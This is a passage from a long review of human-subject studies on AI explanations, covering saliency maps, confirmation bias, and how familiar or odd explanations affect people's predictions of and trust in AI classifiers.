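The theory's inputs are a prior and a set of human maps. To measure the prior, the researchers asked 41 people to predict the AI's answer from the photograph alone. To make the maps, they asked 65 people to outline the regions that were important for the true label and 72 others to do the same for the false label, then averaged the drawings. Another 46 people predicted the AI's answer while viewing its saliency map, and the researchers used the theory to predict this group's answers. The inputs did not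 indicate which photographs the AI had got wrong.

The researchers compared the theory with three rival models. One ignored the saliency map and used only the prior. Another replaced cosine similarity with the sum of the pixel-by-pixel differences between the maps. The third replaced the exponential with a curve on which greater similarity doesn't always mean greater likelihood. For each of the 89 photographs, the researchers set λ using the other 88 and tested every model on the one left out. The full theory had the smallest average squared error. Its error was 0.014 lower than that of the model that ignored the map, but only 0.005 lower than that of the pixel-by-pixel model, the closest rival. So the experiment gives better evidence that people use the map in roughly this way than that they compare maps by cosine similarity.

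Across the photographs, the theory's predictions of how often people would guess the AI's answer had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often they did. This analysis was not preregistered, and the correlation somewhat overstates the theory's accuracy. The predictions already used the success rate of people without maps for each photograph, and those rates differed widely, so even a model that ignored the maps would probably have correlated well. The comparison with the rival models is a better test of the theory.

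The theory also describes someone comparing the AI's map with her own, but in the experiment one group drew the maps and another made the predictions. The results show that one group's average judgments follow another group's average drawings. An average drawing is a reasonable substitute for a person's own map of a toaster or a barn, since most people would outline much the same thing, but it might be less suitable for dermatologists, given how little their lists of signs overlapped in the melanoma study.

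### Why the maps helped most when the AI was wrong

The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the AI's answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without saliency map | 86% | 33% |
| With saliency map | 83% | 47% |

When the AI is right, belief projection already leads people to the correct prediction, so a map adds little. A map can even make their predictions worse, because the AI sometimes responds to odd features while getting the answer right, which makes people suspect a mistake. Belief projection misleads people when the AI is wrong, but the map then tends to fit what they would have drawn for the false label better than what they would have drawn for the true one, as in the barn example. Across all 89 photographs, people correctly predicted the AI's answer eight percentage points more often with maps, but on 33 of the photographs the maps made their predictions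 worse.

People who became more suspicious of the AI in general would also predict more of its mistakes, so, as with following rates, we have to compare the cases where the AI was right with those where it was wrong. Without maps, participants expected the AI to give the true label on 86% of the photographs it got right and 67% of those it got wrong, a gap of 19 points. With maps, the figures were 83% and 53%, a gap of 30 points. So the maps helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the 2021 study by Yang, Vong and colleagues, which combined saliency maps with example images, the gap grew only from 18 to 23 points.

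The overall benefit also depended on the AI being wrong unusually often, 66% of the time in this experiment. The maps added 14 points when the AI was wrong and subtracted 3 when it was right. If that small loss is real, the maps would do more harm than good with an AI that was wrong less than about 18% of the time.

People can compare an AI's explanation with their own only if they have one. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied people predicting an AI's classifications on subjects they knew little about, such as the quality of a wine based on five measurements. They identified strategies by listening to 20 students think aloud, then fitted models of those strategies to the answers of 335 people online. When the explanation listed weights for and against each answer, participants roughly added them up and chose the side with the larger total. When it showed only how important each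 measurement was, some recalled earlier cases with similar values, and others ignored the explanation. None of these strategies requires an explanation of one's own. Belief projection followed by comparison therefore better describes people who know the subject, who are also the people for whom an explanation can be expert-congruent.

### Predicting the answer and believing it

In all these experiments, the researchers hid the AI's answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) explains that showing it would give away what participants are supposed to work out. But researchers studying reliance have to show it.

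According to the theory, when a doctor sees a map like the one she would draw for melanoma, she can infer that the AI probably answered "melanoma". But she can already read that answer on her screen. The participants in the photograph experiments, by contrast, usually knew the true answer but not the AI's. If the researchers had shown them the AI's answer, most people could have spotted the mistakes without an explanation. Chen and colleagues make the same point about any task in which people already know the right answers.

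Explanations that help people answer questions about an AI may not help them answer questions about the image it is judging, and vice versa. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps. In tasks that asked about the AI, such as predicting its answer, the maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. In tasks that asked about the image itself, they helped less often, and usually only when the AI was right. This second pattern is what one would expect if the maps made people more willing to accept the AI's answer.

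People seem to treat familiar reasons as a sign that an answer is right. Chen and colleagues asked participants to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given only the person's age and education. Seventy participants believed that income rises with both and depends more on education. They agreed with the AI 91% of the time when it highlighted education and 84% of the time when it gave the same answers but highlighted age. Chen and colleagues had invented the profiles and the AI's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the extra agreement was justified.

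### When a match is evidence that the answer is right

Trusting an output more because its explanation matches one's own is justified if such matches are more common when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers and is not part of Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory. They applied Bayes' rule to what the output is, while this calculation applies it to whether the output is correct.

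Suppose an AI is right on 80 outputs out of 100. Its reasons match the user's on 70% of the correct outputs and 30% of the incorrect ones. That makes 56 correct outputs with a match and 6 incorrect ones, along with 24 correct outputs without a match and 14 incorrect ones. So:

- chance of being correct after a match: 56 / (56 + 6) = 90%
- chance of being correct after a mismatch: 24 / (24 + 14) = 63%

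The same calculation is easier to generalise in terms of odds:

odds of being correct after a match = odds before × (match rate on correct outputs / match rate on incorrect outputs)

The odds that the output is correct start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. After a match, the odds are therefore about 9.3 to 1, which is again a probability of about 90%. If the ratio is 1, a match doesn't change these odds, and if it is below 1, a match lowers them. In the next table, the AI's accuracy stays at 80% and the match rates vary.

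| Match rate, correct outputs | Match rate, incorrect outputs | Chance correct after a match | Chance correct after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 90% | 63% |
| 40% | 30% | 84% | 77% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 74% | 87% |

Matching reasons are evidence that an output is correct only if they are more common for correct outputs than for incorrect ones. If an AI's reasons match the doctor's on 70% of both, a match is no evidence, even though this AI matches more often than one that does so on 40% of correct and 30% of incorrect outputs. A doctor can easily misjudge this because she sees the matches but may never learn the two rates. If she assumes rates of 70% and 30% when both are really 70%, she will be 90% confident in matched outputs that are right 80% of the time. Her trust is inflated, though her only error is the assumption. Confirmation bias, the tendency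 to favour evidence for what one already believes, could make this worse.

A mismatch can be a poor reason to reject an output, even when a match is good evidence that the output is correct. In the original example, 63% of the mismatched outputs were correct. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output always gives the right one. A user who follows every output is then right 80 times out of 100. If she follows the matches and rejects the mismatches, her discrimination is fairly good, at 40 points, but she is right only 70 times (56 correct outputs followed and 14 wrong ones rejected). Rejecting mismatched outputs improves her accuracy only if they are wrong more than half the time. Otherwise, she does better to treat a mismatch as a reason to look again.

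### Where the condition holds and where it fails

The condition is most plausible when the AI's errors tend to come from responding to the wrong thing, the explanation shows this faithfully, and the user knows what the right thing is. The barn is an example, since nobody would defend "barn" by pointing mainly at the weathervane. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) provides some support. It found that machine attention correlated better with human attention when the AI's predictions were correct, for tasks close to ordinary perception, such as finding what stands out in an image. The pattern was less clear for more complex visual tasks. The evidence is less encouraging for written explanations, where Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent association between expert alignment and accuracy across their seven tasks.

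When people and an AI make the same mistakes, matching explanations become common among wrong outputs, which weakens the condition. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) sorted image classifiers' outputs by whether they were correct and by how much the saliency map overlapped with the region people had marked. They called wrong outputs with a high overlap "confusers". In one, the AI classified a truck with a snowplough as "pickup" where the label was "snowplow". Some confusers may be faults in the labels rather than the AI, such as a vehicle labelled "moped" that the AI classified as a motor scooter. But moles that look like melanomas are real confusers, and can mislead a dermatologist and an AI for the same reasons.

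This problem could grow as AI improves. Developers can often find and fix errors that come from relying on rulers or snowy backgrounds, because the reasons look wrong. The errors that remain may increasingly be ones that experts would make too. The AI would then be right more often, but a match between its explanation and an expert's own would be weaker evidence that it was right in a particular case.

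The condition is also harder to meet when the AI is right for reasons that experts don't know, because fewer of its correct outputs then come with explanations that match the experts' own. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist the saliency maps of a melanoma classifier, some of which covered skin around the lesion. The dermatologist found these especially interesting, since cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible border, and wondered whether the AI was picking up changes too subtle for doctors to see. If it was, a doctor who trusted only maps confined to the lesion would have discounted some of the classifier's best results.

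Other maps from the same classifier highlighted objects that had nothing to do with the skin. These objects appeared only in the dataset's benign images, so the AI could correctly answer "benign" by detecting them. After seeing how often this happened, the dermatologist said "I would discard the model." That was sensible even though the outputs were correct, because relying on these objects would fail in a clinic where they also appear next to melanomas. The calculation above would not reveal this problem if its match rates came from the dataset. A mismatch can therefore be a good warning about future outputs even when it is a poor guide to whether the present one is right.

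When the reasons are unfamiliar, it is often hard to tell which of these situations applies. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the saliency maps of recent vision models had become less aligned with human attention, and treats this as a reason to worry about spurious cues. Some of those models may instead have found valid cues that people don't use, and the saliency maps alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

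Developers can also train a model to give explanations that match people's own. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes training a vision model on records of where people looked in images, after which its saliency maps resembled human attention more closely. Such training could make a match stronger evidence that an output is correct if it made the model worse at imitating human attention when it was wrong. If it makes the reasons look familiar on right and wrong outputs alike, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. To find out which happens, someone has to test the model on cases with known answers and count the matches separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

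## How existing beliefs shape what people take from an explanation

Counting how often explanations match expert reasoning on correct and incorrect outputs shows how much evidence a familiar explanation provides, but not how a particular user will respond to it. She usually already has a view of the case, which affects whether she reads the AI's reasons, how she interprets them and how far they change her mind. Confirmation bias can influence each of these, usually without her intending it.

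### Expected answers get less scrutiny

For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 lay people in 2019 about imagined uses of AI, such as pricing their house or estimating their risk of diabetes. Participants were less keen to see the AI's reasons when its prediction matched what they expected. Some would have stopped at the prediction, and one said they would "not even waste my time" on an explanation. The few who still wanted reasons mostly wanted them for something other than checking the prediction. One wanted to be able to defend the house price to a buyer who complained about it. When the prediction was unexpected, most participants wanted to know why, although some who were sure of their own view would have dismissed the AI without reading further.

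People may not behave as they say they would in an interview. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* provides some behavioural evidence. It tracked dermatologists' eyes and found more fixations when they disagreed with the AI. But complex lesions also drew more fixations, and doctors probably disagree with an AI more often on those.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an experiment on self-diagnosis that randomized whether the AI agreed with participants. In 648 trials overall, 81 lay people read short descriptions of symptoms. Participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted AI recommendation that either confirmed or contradicted their choice, and decided again.

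| | AI confirms | AI contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final diagnosis | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see confirmation bias in the confidence ratings, since an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence from contradiction as she gains from agreement. The ratings are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because people whose confidence in their first diagnosis collapsed presumably switched and then rated their confidence in the new one. Those who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points, but they were the people the contradiction had affected least. Participants also abandoned their own answer 46% of the time, so they were hardly ignoring unwelcome evidence. The experiment can't show whether familiar reasons have an effect of their own, because each recommendation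 came with two or three sentences supporting it, and the reasons were not varied separately from the answer.

Spending less effort on expected answers is partly sensible, because two judgments that agree are more likely to be right than either alone. But the doctor and the AI can make the same mistake. In the dermatologist study by Küper and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, the doctor's first answer was also wrong about half the time, so a doctor who examined the AI's answer only when it surprised her would have missed up to half of its errors. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the AI reinforced pathologists' mistaken estimates of how much of a sample was tumour when it repeated them, an effect termed false confirmation in that study.

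### Filling in the reason behind a highlight

People also supply reasons that an explanation leaves out. When Jin and colleagues showed participants similar past cases as an explanation, the participants compared them and made up a decision process for the AI, although the cases revealed little about how it worked.

Rudin (2018) makes the related objection behind the interpretability gap in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps explaining why a photograph might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a flute look essentially the same. Someone who sees only the husky map will probably conclude that the network recognised the dog. Rudin complains that researchers often show only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

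Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue against such methods in medicine. They doubt that current explanations can support decisions about individual patients, and favour thorough testing of the model instead. One concern is that a doctor who has to supply the model's reason herself will tend to find the one she expected. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) calls this an "illusion of interpretability" and considers it a particular risk when a heat map fits clinical intuition.

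Chanda and colleagues reply that a system can close this gap by naming the feature as well as locating it. The doctor then no longer has to guess what the AI found in a region. But the detector for a named feature may still respond to other things, and the fixed list of signs has no entry for a ruler or a pen mark. If pen marks set off the detector for grey patterns, the doctor would still read "grey patterns" and could notice the error only by checking what the AI had outlined.

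The reply therefore leaves open whether the named reason is faithful. To test faithfulness, Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels that a saliency method had marked as important and measured how much the system's output changed. A large change shows that those pixels mattered, but not that the system treated them as grey patterns, so Rudin's question about what the network does with a region is still unanswered. The evidence about location is more reassuring, since saliency values were on average 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for a model trained without the dermatologists' annotations. This makes it less likely that the system relied on rulers, though it could still respond to the wrong thing within the lesion.

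### Agreeing reasons in an investment game

People may accept some of an explanation's reasons more readily than others, even when it states them in full. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), AI explanations often reinforced the judgments people had already made about news articles, and people became more confident even when the AI's classification differed from the reference label. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured how explanations changed the importance people gave to individual features.

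In their first experiment, 607 lay participants played investors. In each round, an investor had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. She could keep the money or invest it, which returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if he didn't. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

Everyone first judged ten borrowers without AI. For the next 20, one group saw an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and the other saw the same prediction with bars showing how much each trait had counted for or against repayment. Then everyone judged the first ten borrowers again without AI. Nobody received feedback. No group worked without AI throughout, so the unaided rounds before and after served as the comparison.

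Bauer and colleagues estimated the weight of each trait by regression, as the change in the probability of investing that went with a change in the trait. To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction, they compared the two groups:

explanation effect = (change in weight with explanations) − (change in weight with predictions alone)

In the explanations, high competitiveness counted against a borrower and patience counted in his favour, which matched how participants already leaned. While the explanations were on screen, participants more than tripled the weight they gave competitiveness (+240%) and nearly doubled the weight they gave patience (+95%). Much of this increase lasted into the final rounds (+149% and +59%). Participants had initially given agreeableness the most weight, whereas the AI gave it almost none. They cut its weight by 45% while they could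 see the explanations, then returned to roughly their original weighting. Predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on the weight participants gave any trait.

This looks like confirmation bias, but people may simply remember a long bar for competitiveness better than a barely visible one for agreeableness.

The explanations also made decisions worse:

| Share of best-paying decisions | Before, no AI | With AI | After, no AI |
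|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction with explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Most of the damage came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, participants who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. Yet these borrowers repaid about as often as the others (77.4% against 79.8%). Participants had underrated them from the start, and the explanations reinforced that mistake. So a familiar reason can lead people to reject the AI's prediction, even though the AI had already weighed that reason against nine others.

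### Agreeing reasons among property professionals

In the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly. They recruited 153 people from the German property industry, with an average of 13.8 years' experience, to estimate apartments' asking prices per square metre. The apartments differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Participants first used sliders to show how many euros they thought each attribute added or subtracted, and rated their confidence. They then priced eight apartments with no aid, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and the number of euros each attribute had contributed to it. Finally, they set the sliders again without help.

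On average, beliefs about an attribute moved by €166 without aid, €165 with predictions alone and €299 with explanations. The professionals learned almost nothing about what drove the AI's prices from seeing the prices alone, but they did learn from the explanations.

To find out how far people moved towards the explanation, Bauer and colleagues treated the final belief as a mixture:

final belief = a × initial belief + (1 − a) × explanation

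In the regression they estimated the two weights separately, so the weights needn't add up to 1. They counted an explanation as confirming if it gave an attribute the same sign as the professional had, for instance if both had a balcony raising the price. These were the weights on the explanation:

| Professional's initial belief | Explanation contradicts it | Explanation confirms it |
|---|---|---|
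| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Explanations carried about 50% more weight when they confirmed what the professional already believed. The difference was significant for confident beliefs but not for unconfident ones. Confident professionals learned no more than others from explanations that agreed with them, but they learned less from explanations that contradicted them. The contrast between the two confidence levels is only suggestive, since it is about 1.6 times its standard error.

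### How misconceptions persist and spread

If people give less weight to explanations that contradict their beliefs than to ones that confirm them, a wrong belief can survive balanced evidence. Suppose an attribute makes no difference to prices on average, and explanations alternately give it +€600 and −€600. Someone starts out believing it adds €200. After each explanation, her new belief is half her old one plus 45% of the explanation's figure if it confirms her belief, or 15% if it contradicts it (roughly the weights of the confident professionals). Her belief goes from €200 to €370, then €95, then about €318, and eventually swings between €300 and €60, never reaching zero. If she gave both kinds of explanation a weight of 30%, it would swing evenly around zero.

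This is only an illustration, and neither experiment followed people over months of use. But in the investment game, a misconception did persist after the AI was removed. In the final rounds, participants who had seen explanations invested with the most competitive borrowers 44.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for those who had not. Bauer and colleagues worry that the same process could widen divisions between users. If a hiring tool's explanations sometimes showed being female as counting against an applicant, recruiters who already believed women were less productive would become surer of it, while other recruiters' beliefs would change little.

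People can also apply beliefs they picked up from explanations in places where those beliefs don't hold. At the end of the second experiment, each professional priced one apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different market. The AI had not been trained on data from Chemnitz. For Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had shown a high Green vote raising the price by about €652 and a low one lowering it by €613. Professionals who had seen these explanations priced the Chemnitz apartment at €6,092 on average if its district had a high Green vote and €3,140 if it had a low one. Professionals without aid averaged €5,231 and €4,752. Each person priced only one such apartment, so the averages are noisy, and the effect for high-Green districts was only weakly significant. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

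### Could the asymmetry be rational?

Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with what she already believed. That holds if she knows how reliable the explanations are, but if she doesn't, a surprising explanation is also evidence that the AI has got something wrong.

Suppose a professional is 90% sure that balconies raise prices and thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI's explanations are reliable. A reliable explanation gets the direction right 95% of the time, and an unreliable one does so 50% of the time. If the explanation agrees with her, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is reliable to 63%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 22%, so she should learn less from it. Had she been only 50% sure about balconies, neither result would have changed her estimate of its reliability. The experiment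 found the same pattern, with a clear asymmetry between agreeing and disagreeing explanations for confident beliefs and little for unconfident ones. Since unbiased reasoning can also produce this pattern, the role of confidence can't settle whether the professionals were biased.

There is some reason to doubt that the professionals' confidence was justified. The explanations agreed with them about the direction of an effect in only 49.6% of cases, about as often as would happen by chance. Unless many people had left their sliders at zero, either the professionals or the AI must have been a poor guide to direction. In the investment game, the belief that grew stronger was largely mistaken. A person who starts with a wrong belief can update reasonably and still end up more wrong. If she is confident, she has most reason to distrust the explanations that could correct her. Feedback on actual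 outcomes would give her an independent check, but in hiring and lending it often arrives late or covers only accepted applicants.

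## Experiments that vary how human-like an explanation looks

In the experiments by Bauer and colleagues, whether an explanation matched people's beliefs depended on what a real model had learned. Other researchers have controlled this by keeping the AI's answers fixed and changing how closely its explanations resemble ones a person would give. A familiar explanation might raise trust compared with no explanation, an odd one might lower it, or both effects might occur.

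### Odd highlights on pictures of cats and dogs

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, used a task whose answers anyone can check. They showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels that they said came from a classifier. There was no classifier, and the researchers set the labels so that either 95% or 70% were right. A third of the students saw only the labels, a third also saw red boxes around distinctive features such as ears and snouts, and a third also saw red boxes around background trees or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and revised or dropped any that 14 test viewers didn't rate as intended.

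The students then saw 50 new photographs without labels or boxes and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. The share of "yes" answers served as an indirect estimate of the system's accuracy. Finally, the students estimated its accuracy directly as a percentage.

Students who saw meaningless boxes gave lower indirect estimates than both other groups. Their direct estimates were significantly lower only when compared with those of the group that saw no boxes. Meaningful boxes didn't raise either estimate above the level without boxes. All the students could see how often the labels were right, so the boxes affected their opinion of the system beyond the effect of its record.

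Nourani and colleagues' description of the low estimates as underestimation is debatable. The indirect measure was a forecast, and a system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well do worse on new photographs. A student could have had good reason to expect more failures than she had seen.

The study was also small, with about ten students for each combination of accuracy and box type, or 20 per box type when the two accuracy levels are pooled. With groups of 20, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Students who saw a 95% accurate system also had little room to overestimate its accuracy. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that meaningless boxes lower people's estimates, but weak evidence that meaningful boxes don't raise them.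 It can't show whether explanations help people spot errors, because the boxes were equally meaningful on right and wrong labels.

### What people report and what they follow

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied accuracy much more widely. Their 286 valid participants judged whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then judged them again while seeing a classifier's verdicts. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The researchers made the 3% version by training the 97% one on swapped labels.

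Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw four highlighted words per tweet, which were either faithful (the words that most influenced the verdict) or random. To check how faithful the highlights were, the researchers gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. It repeated its original verdict at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

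The table shows participants' average scores on a 19-item trust questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) later supported this, finding that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected trust more than its expressed confidence did. For the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered trust and faithful ones didn't raise it, which resembles the pattern among the students. For the 97% classifier, both kinds lowered trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that even faithful highlights can disappoint people who expect human-like reasoning, because the highlights reflect statistical associations.

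Participants' behaviour did not match the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people gave up a correct judgment to follow a wrong verdict. With the 97% accurate classifier, they did so 36% of the time when they saw faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. The group with no highlights, which reported the most trust, was therefore the least likely to be misled. Faithful highlights also went with slightly more accepted corrections than no highlights (32% against 26%), but the increase in accepted mistakes was much larger. However, a classifier this accurate gave each participant about one mistake to follow, so the 36% represents only around ten people. The researchers also call this measure ambiguous.

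Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They asked 80 people to guess whether Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them an AI's suggestions. Half the participants also saw invented explanations, each based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people in this group followed the AI, yet the group reported trusting it more than those who saw no explanations. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so this result is also fragile.

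For the 3% classifier, the highlights did not significantly change stated trust or behaviour. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. This is only partly reassuring, because participants could tell without an explanation that nearly every verdict was wrong. The tweets were easy cases on which all the original annotators had agreed, and participants had just judged them for themselves.

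The highlights probably weren't reasons a reader would give for those verdicts either. Swapping the labels should leave mostly the same words informative, so a faithful highlight would often mark an insult as the reason for the verdict "not offensive". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an expert-congruent explanation could win trust for a bad AI, especially one whose errors are hard to see.

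### Explanations that show people where to look

Explanations can be more useful when they direct people to evidence they might otherwise miss than when they put a red box around something easy to recognise, such as a dog. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) studied the first kind using cooking videos in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*. Participants answered 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. A real system marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions, objects and locations it had probably detected there.

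About 40 people worked without AI. There were three more groups of about 40 people each. One group saw the AI's answers alone, another saw the answers with their real explanations, and the third saw the answers with explanations taken from other questions. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 questions in all three groups, and participants learned the correct answer after each question.

Compared with people who saw only the answers, those with mismatched explanations agreed with the AI less and made more errors. Those with real explanations agreed with it more and made fewer errors, so a good explanation did increase reliance here. These two results are enough to show what happened on the 16 questions the AI got right:

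number of agreements − number of errors = 2 × (correct AI answers followed) − 16

Agreeing with a wrong answer adds one to both agreements and errors, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The mismatched explanations must therefore have led people to reject more correct answers, which is under-reliance, and the real ones must have led them to accept more correct answers. Nourani and colleagues also suggest that the real explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes, but this doesn't follow from the averages.

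They attribute the under-reliance to a loss of trust. The mismatched explanations may instead have misdirected people, since someone pointed to a part of the video with no orange in it might reasonably answer "no". The groups' estimates of the AI's accuracy didn't differ significantly, which fits misdirection better than a loss of trust.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* compared human-made with machine-made highlights in a reading task. 136 people judged whether an AI had correctly answered questions about short passages, and half of its answers were wrong. Some participants saw words that earlier participants had highlighted to justify their own answers. Others saw highlights from one of two saliency methods, integrated gradients or conservative LRP. The researchers told everyone that the highlights came from the AI, and limited the machine-made ones to 15 words, about as many as people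 had marked.

Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale when the machine highlights came from integrated gradients. But they didn't report significantly more trust in the AI. The human highlights also did no better than a control that only highlighted the AI's answer in the passage, so people may have liked them for pointing to the right sentence rather than for resembling their own reasoning.

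| What participants saw | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| No highlights | 79% |
| Conservative LRP | 73% |
| Human highlights | 72% |
| AI's answer highlighted | 72% |

These differences were not significant. The gap between integrated gradients and human highlights is about 1.7 standard errors, even if all the judgments are treated as independent. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small to detect or rule out modest effects.

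Participants who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.38). Afroogh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people handled wrong predictions best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. But the correlation partly reflects the AI's high error rate. Participants accepted 95% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so those who trusted it less could do much better by rejecting more answers. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same wariness might have made them less accurate.

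### Clear reasons that people object to

An explanation can also lower trust by making an objectionable reason easy to see. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw a model's loan recommendations with charts or tables showing how inputs such as education, working hours and sex had affected each one. The model was biased, recommending loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women on a test set.

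The researchers first compared six existing ways of displaying the explanations. To measure comprehension, they asked participants what the model had decided, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed towards each decision. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). Once the researchers accounted for how biased people thought the model was, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

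They then ran three experiments, with effects in standard deviations:

- Stating the effect of each input outright, where people previously had to infer it from a graph, raised comprehension by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22. Trust fell by 0.26.
- Replacing the model with one that recommended loans to men and women, and to older and younger people, at similar rates raised trust by 0.44.
- With the biased model, a more complex display that made the bias less noticeable led to 0.20 more trust than a simplified one. Comprehension was almost the same.

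In this case, the loss of trust looks justified. People understood that the model was using the applicant's sex and thought it shouldn't. The last experiment shows that developers could regain some of that trust by changing the display but not the unfair model. But the researchers measured trust only through ratings, and their questions about discrimination may have made people more alert to it. People also trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, so even a clear explanation doesn't guarantee that people will judge a model impartially.

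### Do odd explanations matter more than familiar ones?

The cats-and-dogs study and the results for the 76% classifier suggest that an odd explanation lowers trust more reliably than a familiar one raises it. Belief projection could explain this. If people already assume that an AI reasons as they do, a familiar explanation tells them little new, while an odd one violates their expectations.

Suppose a user is 90% sure that a classifier uses the animal and not the background. She expects it to be 95% accurate if it uses the animal and 60% accurate if it uses the background, so before seeing any explanation she should expect 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. An explanation that convinces her it uses the animal raises her estimate by 3.5 points, and one that convinces her it uses the background lowers it by 31.5 points.

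These numbers are invented, but they show the asymmetry needn't be a bias. They also imply that it should reverse for suspicious users. Someone only 10% sure the classifier looked at the animal would start at 63.5%, gain 31.5 points from the familiar explanation and lose 3.5 from the odd one.

A much larger experiment provides the strongest evidence that odd explanations don't always lower trust. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) recruited 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Several groups saw the same model's predictions with different saliency maps: the model's real maps, maps from a model trained to rely partly on the background, or random patches away from the face. The researchers measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's predictions, and found no significant differences among these groups or between them and a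 group that saw no maps.

Participants rated even the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. One participant noticed that the AI was bad at recognising faces but still followed it because "the ages sound mostly correct". People may care less about odd reasons when the answer seems plausible. However, the data don't rule out a sizeable effect of random maps, since the confidence interval included guesses moving almost 1.5 years further from the prediction.

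There is also evidence that familiar explanations can raise trust. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023), in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, asked people to estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with an AI's advice. Human-like explanations raised trust when the AI was accurate but had no overall effect. Dermatologists have also reported more trust in an AI that gave reasons in their own terms.

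Written explanations seem especially persuasive. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more of a language model's answers as correct, including wrong ones, when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, text and bar charts persuaded people to accept correct suggestions more often than highlights or no explanation did. The early failures to find a benefit from familiar explanations may therefore be due more to the use of boxes and highlighted words than to familiarity.

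Even an explanation with no content may be enough to gain people's trust. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), tested a nutrition recommender on 30 people and found that they trusted it about as much when its explanations conveyed no information as when they were real. With only about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

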